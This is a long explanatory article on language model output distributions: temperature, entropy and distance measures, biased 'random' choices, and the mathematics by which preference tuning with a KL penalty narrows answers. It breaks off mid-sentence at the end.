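# How language models distribute their answers, and who benefits when the distribution is skewed

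## What is a model's output distribution, and why does it act like a policy?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a prompt, and the software around it picks one. So when a question has several acceptable answers, such as which running shoe to buy or which party has the better housing plan, the model can give different answers, some more likely than others. The output distribution is the set of probabilities of the possible answers to one prompt, with different wordings of the same answer counted together.

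Someone who asks a question once sees one answer and learns almost nothing about how likely the others were. When a million people ask, the probability of each answer determines roughly how many of them receive it, so a shoe company or a political party has an obvious interest in those probabilities.

### From tokens to answers

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and what it has written so far. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the reply ends. A whole reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. If a model answers a question about holidays with "New" 50% of the time, and follows "New" with "Zealand" 80% of the time, the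 reply "New Zealand" has a probability of 40%.

Most answers can be worded in many ways, so an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two replies mean the same thing, so the answer Paris has a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1. To group replies automatically, the researchers used a second, smaller model to check whether two replies implied each other in the context of the question, and merged them only if the implication held both ways. They labelled 300 replies by hand and found that the check was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

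Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give the same idea a compact form. A parser φ reads each reply y and extracts the outcome x that it states. The probability of an outcome is then the sum over all replies that state it:

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

They put replies that state no valid outcome in a separate category. Open questions need such a category too, since "it depends" and refusals also account for some of the probability.

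A researcher can find these numbers in two ways. With access to a model's internals, they can ask a multiple-choice question and read off the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and so on. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) describes this as the standard method for survey questions. Without that access, they can ask the same question many times and count how often each group of equivalent replies appears, a substitution that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also describes. Counting is noisier. In 100 repeats, an answer with a true probability of 60% will often appear 55 or 65 times.

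### Temperature

Before drawing a token, the software can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. For an answer one token long, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a million people ask a model a question that it answers with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. At temperature T = 1, these probabilities don't change, so about 600,000 people get A. At T = 0.5, each probability is raised to the power 1/T = 2, which gives 0.36 and 0.16. These rescale to about 69% and 31%, so about 690,000 people get A.

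| Setting | Split | People told A | People told B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 60/40 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| T = 0.5 | about 69/31 | 692,000 | 308,000 |
| T = 0.2 | about 88/12 | 884,000 | 116,000 |
| Always take the top answer | 100/0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

These counts vary little by chance. With a million independent draws at T = 1, the number of people told A will nearly always be within 1,500 of 600,000. The model's underlying probabilities are the same in every row, so B loses its entire audience because of a setting that has nothing to do with B's merits.

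Temperature acts on each token separately, so when answers are longer than one token, it can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model answers "Cedar" 40% of the time, "The Alder" 35% and "The Birch" 25%. Cedar is the most likely answer, but "The" is the most likely first token, at 60%. A system that always takes the most likely token will therefore always answer "The Alder". *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes this token-level temperature from a global version that rescales the probabilities of whole answers. Only the global version is sure to keep the answers in their original order of likelihood.

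Raising the temperature is a poor way to correct a skewed distribution. For one-token answers, it can bring a 60/40 split between A and B arbitrarily close to 50/50, but it can never make B more likely than A. In longer texts, it also makes nonsense more likely. At a temperature of 1.4, a model that Slocum and colleagues tested began to produce strings that were not words. Arabi and colleagues also attribute the skew to the model's probabilities, so changing the sampling step only partly corrects it.

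### Two senses of "policy"

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a policy is the rule that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x and the action is the reply y, so researchers write the model as π(y | x) and call it a policy. The term doesn't imply that anyone decided on the result. For instance, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines models that make recommendations over several turns of conversation, and it calls their probabilities over the options a "choice policy". It compares these probabilities with those of an ideal statistical reasoner given the same conversation. The two matched most closely when the reasoner's probabilities were sharpened with an exponent of about 4, which would turn a 60/40 split into roughly 84/16.

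In public life, a policy is a rule that an institution applies to everyone whose case fits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, says that because many people with different needs send the same message, Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, and looking for the response that works best across all of them. Most of these users are curious or want to stay safe, so telling them what not to mix is probably fine.

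Anthropic applies the exercise mainly to harmful requests, but it also applies to recommendations. If 1,000 people ask which accounting software to buy, none of them is dangerous, and any of three products might suit them well enough. The suppliers, who are not in the conversation, have the most to lose.

A chatbot's habit affects far more people than a human adviser's. If an adviser with 500 clients a year drifts from recommending A 60% of the time to 88%, about 140 of them get a different recommendation, and another adviser probably has the opposite habit. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week and describes them using it to evaluate options and make decisions. If one in a thousand of them asks about a particular choice in a given week, the same drift changes about 280,000 recommendations, all toward A. Nothing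 offsets that shift unless people also consult other models with different habits.

That arithmetic is a simplification. People phrase their questions differently, and companies that build on a model add their own instructions, so a product's recommendation share (the fraction of repeated answers that recommend it) is an average over many distributions. Averaging may cancel out a preference that appears only under certain phrasings, but not one that appears under all of them. People also ignore advice, so a share of recommendations is at most a share of attention, and how much of that attention leads to sales or votes has to be measured.

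Individual users have little reason to object to a narrow distribution. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other measures. If a model names the minimum wage 99% of the time, no user gets an absurd answer, but the views of 45% of the public almost disappear from what it tells people. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models writers' reliance on AI as a game, identifies a similar gap between private and public interest. If readers and students benefit from variety in a community's writing, individual authors don't take that benefit into account. A model should put all its probability on "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so concentration is a problem only when other answers are also acceptable.

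### Measuring spread and difference

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. The formula multiplies each probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and flips the sign:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.67 and an 88/12 split has an entropy of 0.37. When answers are grouped by meaning, as *CoE* (2026) explains, entropy is zero if one meaning has all the probability and highest if every meaning is equally likely. In Kuhn and colleagues' Paris example, grouping lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33 because the two wordings of "Paris" count as one answer. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more likely, so 60/40 and 40/60 splits have the same entropy.

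Total variation distance compares two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

In the inequality example, the model's share for the minimum wage is 44 points above the survey's, and its combined share for the other measures is 44 points below, so the distance is 0.44. This means 44% of the model's answers would have to change to match the survey. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no answers. Meister and colleagues average this distance over questions and groups of people to score how closely a model matches human opinion.

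Jaccard overlap compares two lists, which is useful when a model recommends several things at once. It is the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If a model names five hotels on Monday and five on Tuesday, with three in common, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. The measure ignores order, so it stays the same if a hotel drops from first place to fifth.

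### Where the probabilities come from

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with a base model that learns only to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Its probabilities roughly follow what people have written. If a user asks it a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a web page might.

Preference tuning turns the language model into an assistant. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements by giving each reply a score. The developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but skips the reinforcement learning.

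Training a model only for high scores might lead it to produce strange outputs, so developers use a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point, the reference model. The penalty is named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and its strength is called β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and they prove that training with this penalty can turn a majority preference among human judges into near-certainty in the model.

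### Three sources of skew

A distribution can lean towards one party or product because of the training data, the tuning, or web pages the model reads while it answers.

Training data favours whatever people write about most. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models gave housing about four times too much and pensions roughly a third of what they should have had. A simple left-wing lean would predict generous pensions, so the study concludes that a topic's prominence in the training text matters at least as much as any ideology that tuning adds. This conclusion is inferred from the pattern of answers, because all four models were tuned and comparing them cannot separate the effect of the training data from the effect of tuning.

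Tuning brings in the preferences of the people who judge the replies and of the reward model trained to predict their judgments. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measures a reward model's preferences by converting its scores for the possible answers to a survey question into probabilities (each score is exponentiated, then rescaled) and comparing them with real respondents' answers. A gap of 0.4 between the scores of two opinions becomes a 60/40 split. The reward model therefore has an opinion distribution, and training pushes the chatbot towards the answers that score highly.

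Retrieved pages change a model's answer without changing the model. Many chatbots search the web and add what they find to the prompt, so whoever writes the pages supplies part of the input. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), invented brands with neutral descriptions never beat an established brand. Some won recommendations, but only after their descriptions were rewritten to appeal to AI systems.

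Who can correct a skew depends on its source. A developer can change the training data or the tuning, while a rival company can change a web page within hours. Each source also needs a different test. Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows what tuning changed, and asking one model the same question with web search on and off shows what the pages contributed. The effect of training data is the hardest to measure from outside because few developers publish the data.

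## Are a model's random choices random?

Requests for random choices have an agreed correct distribution, unlike most open questions, so it is easier to tell how far a model's answers are from it. If someone asks for a number from 1 to 100 with every number equally likely, each should come up 1% of the time. No number is a better answer than the others, so there is no good reason for a model to favor one.

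### Numbers, letters and coins

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave such requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They made each request 200 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a separate call, so the model had no record of its earlier picks.

| Request | Most frequent answer | Its share | Fair share |
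|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 3.8% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

If a club used GPT-4o to draw a raffle with 100 tickets, the holder of ticket 42 would win 78% of the time and the other 99 people would share the remaining 22%. Whoever called heads in a coin toss would have the same kind of advantage. Telling the model not to pick 42 doesn't make the draw fair, because it then picks 37 in 52% of calls. The favoured ticket also depends on which company's model the club uses. Jang and colleagues tested models from five other families, whose favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

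Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, ran similar tests on Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models. They asked for one draw per call, about a thousand times, and compared the results with three targets: digits from 0 to 9, decimals between 0 and 1, and a bell curve. The four models they checked with statistical tests failed on all three targets. Base models came closer to even odds. The tuned model Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while its base version put no more than 14% on any digit, which suggests that tuning causes much of the problem.

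Some favourites, such as 7 and 42, are probably common in the training data. Others depend on the order of the options. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favoured "up". When Gu and colleagues moved "up" and "down" to the front, it favoured "left" and "right". Someone who asks a model to pick at random from a list of applicants may therefore be leaving the choice to whoever put the list in order.

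*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) reports the broadest test, in which 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, drew numbers from 15 distributions. For each distribution, a model generated 1,000 numbers in one reply and another 1,000 through separate requests. It passed if a statistical test detected no difference between its numbers and genuine draws. With a single reply, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed on none.

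A model can fail this test with a small error. With 1,000 draws, a model asked to flip a coin that lands heads 70% of the time will usually fail if its true rate is off by more than about four percentage points. But the errors Jang and colleagues measured are far larger.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues also told GPT-4o which distribution to follow. Asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect the answer. Another prompt asked for a 50/50 split between the first and last of five options. The model avoided the middle three, as instructed, but chose the first every time.

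Raising the temperature could not fix this. For some targets, the model's preferred answer was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. By the temperature formula, turning odds like that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Gu and colleagues raised their models' temperature as high as 10, but the draws still failed the tests, and many replies no longer followed the requested format.

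Yet GPT-4o could describe the same distributions well. When Jang and colleagues asked it to state the probabilities or list sample answers in a single reply, the resulting distribution was on average 0.03 from the target in total variation distance. When they asked for one answer at a time, the best of the eight ways they tried averaged 0.43.

That comparison is biased toward the descriptions, because the prompt contained the target and the model needed to do little more than copy it. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and left the results out of the prompt. GPT-4o's descriptions were on average 0.22 from the real results, while the answers it gave when playing 100 different respondents were 0.46 away. Meister and colleagues had already found that descriptions were more accurate on opinion surveys.

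Asking a model to follow a procedure, such as picking a number from 1 to 100 and answering A if the number is 70 or lower, helps only a little, because the model still has to pick the number and it tends to pick 42. Jang and colleagues found that the average distance was 0.48 with prompts of this kind, compared with 0.52 for a plain request.

Lists are easier because the model can take its earlier entries into account. When Gu and colleagues included all the previous draws in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's digits were spread fairly evenly, although it tended to jump away from the digit it had just picked. Access to earlier entries probably also explains why the models in Zhao and colleagues' tests did better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply. A million people who each ask once are making separate requests, so the worse results for separate requests apply to them.

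### Tests, patrols and generated people

Teachers and publishers use language models to write multiple-choice tests, where the correct answer should be equally likely to appear in each position. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 medical questions each and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, but the models still strongly favoured some positions. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models, asked to write a question with four options, usually made C the correct one.

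Suppose half the correct answers on a 40-question, four-option test are C. A student who knows nothing and always marks C will score 20, while random guessing would give about 10. That student gains at the expense of those who learned the material, and the school can no longer rely on the scores.

In a security setting, skewed choices benefit an attacker. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker who studied the pattern could not exploit it. If the models had done this, an attack on any one server would succeed 75% of the time. But Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and server B in almost all the rest. An attacker who noticed this and chose the server inspected least often would succeed 99.9% of the time, and the server's owner might not find out about the weakness until the attack.

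Zhao and colleagues also asked the six models to write 1,000 descriptions of a person wearing a coat, as prompts for an image generator. Developers use such prompts to build sets of synthetic pictures. The instructions gave a demographic mix based on US census figures: 50.5% female, 57.5% White, 20% Hispanic, 12.6% Black, 6.5% Asian and 3.4% other. The models systematically missed these targets.

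Who gains depends on which way a model errs. A model that always chose the largest group, as GPT-4o did in the 70/30 test, would describe 1,000 White people and none of the 425 people from other groups that the developer asked for. Software trained on the pictures could then work less well for those groups. The developer may not notice the error without counting.

### Averages and ideals

Repetition makes a model's preference for a particular number easy to spot, but a preference for what is good or healthy would be harder to see because each answer might look like a plausible fact about the world.

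Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, looked for such a preference in GPT-4, and they published a larger version of the work as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). They asked three separate questions about each of several hundred quantities, such as hours of television per day. One asked for the average, A, another for the ideal, I, and the last simply for "the number", which they treated as a sample, S. They then measured how far the sample had drifted from the average towards the ideal:

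$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{(A - S)\times\mathrm{sign}(A - I)}{|A - I|}$$

A score of 0 means the sample equals the reported average, and 1 means it equals the ideal. A negative score means the sample moved away from the ideal. In one run, GPT-4 gave 3.5 hours of television as the average, 2 as the ideal and 2.5 as the sample. The sample moved 1 hour of the 1.5 hours between the average and the ideal, so its score was about 0.67.

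In the larger version, 304 of 444 samples fell on the ideal side of the average, compared with about 222 expected by chance. The share ranged from 54% to 78% across the models tested. The tuned version of each Llama model had a higher share than its base version, but most of the base models showed the drift too.

Skewed distributions of behaviour may explain part of this result. A few heavy drinkers or constant liars raise the average, so most people fall below it, and an accurate random draw usually would too. Because the ideal for harmful habits is also low, the measure would count such a draw as drift towards the ideal.

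An experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues showed GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, with a grade beside each figure, and asked for the first number that came to mind. When the hours averaged 45, the model's answers averaged 46 if high figures earned good grades and 31 if low figures did. Only the grades and the description of the hobby's health effects changed, so the skew of the data can't explain the difference. The answers were much further from the average when low figures earned good grades, and in some other ranges of hours the shift was small.

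If the effect is real, a "random" sample can contain a value judgement the user never asked for. A health planner who used a model to simulate a town's drinking would get figures that were too low and might fund too few clinics. The project's website, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), advises users to treat samples as "opinions with a moral tilt, not neutral draws".

In the study's medical example, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate fell on the ideal side of its reported average, and the ideal was usually shorter than the average. Optimistic estimates help a hospital that needs beds, at least at first, but hurt patients who go home too early. Some of those short estimates may be accurate, though, because recovery times are probably skewed in the same way as drinking.

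Sivaprasad and colleagues also argue that the models' ideals differ from people's, but their evidence for this is weak. They compared the drift scores of humans and GPT-4 and found no correlation. The GPT-4 scores came from samples that included 3.7 calories a day and 3.2 hours of sleep a night. Most of those samples were close to 3 whatever the question, which looks more like a bias towards that number than a view about how people should live.

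*Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling* (2026), a later and informal set of experiments on the small model GPT-4o mini, found much less drift towards the ideal, which appeared for 11 of 25 everyday quantities. For several others, the model gave the same figure for the average, the ideal and the sample. The experiments covered only one small model, with ten runs per question, which is too little evidence to overturn the earlier result, but they are a reason not to assume that every model has the same bias towards the ideal.

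### Outside randomness and random strings

The most reliable remedy is to get the randomness from ordinary software, which has good random number generators. A model that can run code can call one, or the application can draw a random number and put it in the prompt. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could turn a supplied random number into a draw from the requested distribution, although they made mistakes when the conversion was complicated. Models could also work through a random number generator's code step by step, but this takes far too much computation to repeat for every draw.

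In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) propose a method that needs no outside tools. They prompt the model to write a random string and then use it to make the choice. For a coin flip, the model might write "kQ7", add the standard numerical codes of the characters (107 + 81 + 55 = 243), and call tails because the total is odd.

This can work even if the characters are somewhat biased, because adding them together dilutes the bias. Misaki and Akiba prove that, for independent characters and a choice among M options (with M prime, in the simplest case), the distance from an even distribution is at most

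$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

plus an error that comes from counting a limited number of draws. Here n is the length of the string and dᵢ is the distance of character i from an even spread over the M possible remainders. If each character's code is even 75% of the time, then dᵢ is 0.25 and every extra character halves the remaining bias. After ten characters, the coin is within 0.05 percentage points of fair.

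The method brought the results closer to the target in 24 of 25 comparisons, covering five models and five kinds of choice. The exception was QwQ-32B's fair coin flip, where the error rose by 40% from a very low starting point. GPT-4o's error on a lopsided two-way choice fell by 92%.

The weak point is the string, since the model has to write that too. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 "random" strings of 16 characters from each of six models. All six favoured certain characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. The proof allows for a mild bias towards some characters, but repetition is a bigger problem. When Guo and colleagues used the method with another model, Qwen3.5-27B, many of its strings began with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2". Those characters add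 no randomness, and if the whole string repeats, the same calculation gives the same answer.

Guo and colleagues instead have the model write two strings, shuffle each, and compare them position by position. The model records a 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If both strings share the same bias, neither is more likely to have the higher code, so most of the bias cancels out. The model then reads the ones and zeros as a binary number and converts it into a draw.

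In 24 of 25 tests, this method came closer to the target than both plain requests and String Seed of Thought. But the tests used continuous distributions such as the bell curve, and Misaki and Akiba designed String Seed of Thought mainly for choices among fixed options. Some bias remains because ties count as 0. A model that drew evenly from only 29 characters would record a 1 about 48% of the time. Two strings written in the same reply may also not be independent.

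All of these remedies require someone to notice that a choice should be random and to set the odds. That is easy for a raffle or an answer key. But a person who asks which running shoe to buy isn't asking for a random draw, and even a perfect random number generator cannot determine how often to recommend each brand.

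## Why does preference tuning narrow the distribution?

If 55% of the people who judge a chatbot's replies prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B, training with the usual settings pushes the model towards giving A 88% of the time or more, rather than 55%. This happens even if every judgement is honest and the training works as designed, because of the way preference tuning turns votes into rewards and rewards into probabilities.

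### From votes to rewards

To turn raters' choices between pairs of replies into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. In this formula, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for them, r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50/50 split. The developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With enough comparisons of A and B, the best fit reproduces the share p of raters who chose A, which fixes the gap between the two scores:

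$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An 80/20 split among raters gives a gap in scores of 1.39, and a 55/45 split gives a gap of 0.20. So far, no information about the split has been lost, because anyone who knows the scores can calculate it.

### From rewards to probabilities

The next step sets these rewards against the KL penalty. For a given prompt, the developers want the policy π that maximises

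$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Some rearranging turns the objective into

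$$J(\pi) = \beta\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Dividing A's probability by B's makes Z cancel. Putting in the Bradley-Terry gap then gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

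Slocum and colleagues prove that tuning multiplies each answer's reference probability by the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β, and then rescales the results. DPO has the same best policy, so the proof covers it too.

The exponent causes the narrowing. It ranges from 10 to 100 at the usual values of β, 0.1 to 0.01. The table shows how often the tuned model gives answer A when the reference model gives A and B equally often.

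| Raters' split (A/B) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model is equally likely to give either before tuning, then tuning at β = 0.1 has the same effect as sampling from the raters' votes at a temperature of 0.1. If a million people ask the tuned model this question, about one of them will get B.

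With more than two answers, p becomes the share of raters who like an answer best, if a single set of scores can describe everyone's choices. In the inequality survey, where 55% chose a higher minimum wage, a model that initially gave every answer equally often would name the minimum wage 99.996% of the time after tuning at β = 0.1. An answer can dominate even without a majority. If raters split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% among four answers, the same tuning would produce the first in about 75% of replies.

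### What the result assumes

The derivation pools all the raters. A 55/45 split might mean that 55% of raters always choose A, or that every rater chooses A 55% of the time. The reward model is the same in both cases, although the first is a lasting disagreement between groups and the second is closer to indifference.

Pooling also gives whoever recruits the raters a lot of influence. If a change in the pool raises support for A from 45% to 55%, A's share of the answers at β = 0.1 rises from 12% to 88%. A party or supplier whose supporters are slightly underrepresented among the raters could lose most of its audience, even if the public is evenly divided.

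The derivation also assumes an accurate reward model, and the exponent amplifies errors as much as real preferences. If 400 raters compare two equally good answers, chance will produce a split of 52.5/47.5 or wider about a third of the time. At β = 0.1, a 52.5/47.5 split becomes 73/27, and at β = 0.01 the losing answer almost disappears. Real reward models learn from many prompts at once, which averages out some of this noise but can spread one mistake across many questions.

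The result describes where training would end up if it ran to the optimum. Developers often stop earlier, and a model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. The table therefore shows which way training pushes a model, but only measurements can show how far real models have moved. More judgements would reduce the chance errors but not the exponent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the broader point that such mechanisms persist however much preference data developers have.

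### Which part of the training is at fault?

Mode collapse is the concentration of an output distribution on one or a few answers when others are also acceptable. Researchers largely agree on the formula above but disagree about which part of training causes mode collapse.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because it does two jobs with one setting. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out the identity behind this argument:

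$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term, H, is the entropy, so it rewards variety. The second term rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Because β multiplies both, a developer can't lower it to let the model differ more from the reference model without also reducing the reward for variety.

Developers have good reason to weaken that tie by lowering β. Suppose a reference model gives a useless answer 90% of the time and a useful one 10% of the time, and 95% of raters prefer the useful one. At β = 1, the tuned model still gives the useless answer 32% of the time. At β = 0.1, it almost never does. But on a question where β = 1 would preserve a 55/45 split between two good answers, lowering β to 0.1 shrinks the 45% minority to 12%. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy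 and cross-entropy terms of the KL penalty separate weights.

Their diagnosis doesn't justify dropping the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. With the penalty, every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents this as proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But an answer can meet that standard with a probability of one in a million, which is worth almost nothing to a supplier.

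In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute the narrowing to the objective as a whole. With a weak penalty, the objective's optimum, π*, is itself concentrated, so a better training method or more computing power would only bring the model closer to a narrow distribution. They calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

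Raters and the reference model can favour different answers. Suppose the reference model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, while raters prefer A by 55 to 45. The tuned model then gives A 23% of the time at β = 0.2 and 86% at β = 0.05. The two answers are equally likely only at a β of about 0.09. The value of β therefore determines whether the tuned model gives the reference model's favourite or the raters' favourite more often, and both get a substantial share only within a narrow range of β.

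When two answers earn the same reward, β has no effect on the odds between them. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy therefore keeps the odds between two correct answers the same as in the reference model. If one correct answer starts out 15 times as likely as another, it should stay 15 times as likely.

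To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The formula explains the preference for 1 better than it explains the total collapse. Unless the starting odds were already extreme, a model that gives only one number is more skewed than the formula's target.

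Raising the reward for correct but unlikely answers made the target distribution even, and many runs then produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. So the target matters, even if it isn't the whole explanation.

The overshoot may come from the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the maximising of average reward. Each answer's contribution to the average is its reward times its current probability, so training adjusts frequent answers more strongly than rare ones. In an idealised version of training, the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

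$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where aᵢ is the amount by which answer i's reward exceeds the model's current average. If two answers are both correct, a is the same for each, and the one that is already more likely pulls ahead.

For example, a model might start with 30% on one correct answer, 20% on another and 50% on a wrong one. Under this equation, the correct answers are at about 82% and 17% by the time the wrong one has fallen to 1%. The split between the correct answers has gone from 60/40 to 83/17, although both earned the same reward.

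Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a program that moves across a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. There are 35 paths to the first endpoint and seven to the second. The program found both early in training but eventually went to the first nearly every time. Something similar could happen with text, since an answer with many possible wordings may start with an advantage over one with a single wording.

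They go further and call collapse inevitable whenever training maximises average reward, even with a KL penalty. Their proof doesn't support that, because it leaves out the penalty, which pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model. The push towards the leading answer also weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the remaining answers then receive close to the average reward.

Dymetman's analysis helps reconcile these accounts. If rewards are only 1 or 0, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns the same average reward as one that varies among all the correct answers. Adding a KL penalty favours variety, because the fully correct distribution closest to the reference model is the reference distribution with the wrong answers removed.

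But a model may be unable to represent that distribution, and always repeating one correct answer is much easier to learn. Dymetman built a toy model that writes three-symbol sequences, choosing each symbol after the first based only on the one before it. A sequence counted as correct if its first and last symbols matched, as they did in nine of the 27 possible sequences. At β = 0.1, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. When the model could represent the varied distribution, it still collapsed under a weak penalty, because training pushed it so strongly towards correctness early on.

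The rewards, β and the reference model together determine the target, and training can overshoot it. All these accounts attribute narrowing to what developers train the model to maximise, so fixing bugs won't remove it. They lead to different repairs: weighting variety and closeness to the reference model separately, adjusting the rewards, or, in Sinha and colleagues' case, dividing each reward by how often the answer already appears. When a language model had to find all the valid explanations for a set of observations, dividing rewards this way raised the share it found from 16% to 44% on one task and from 32% to 90% on another.

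These explanations don't apply to all fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training a model to imitate example answers, instead of maximising a reward, can leave its answers either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

### A bias towards familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that part of the narrowing comes from the raters' preferences, which the accounts so far take as given. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge statements that are easy to read as more truthful. Raters may therefore favour familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias.

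They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives a reply, since base models learn from a vast amount of ordinary writing. In their model, leaving aside a noise term, the reward is

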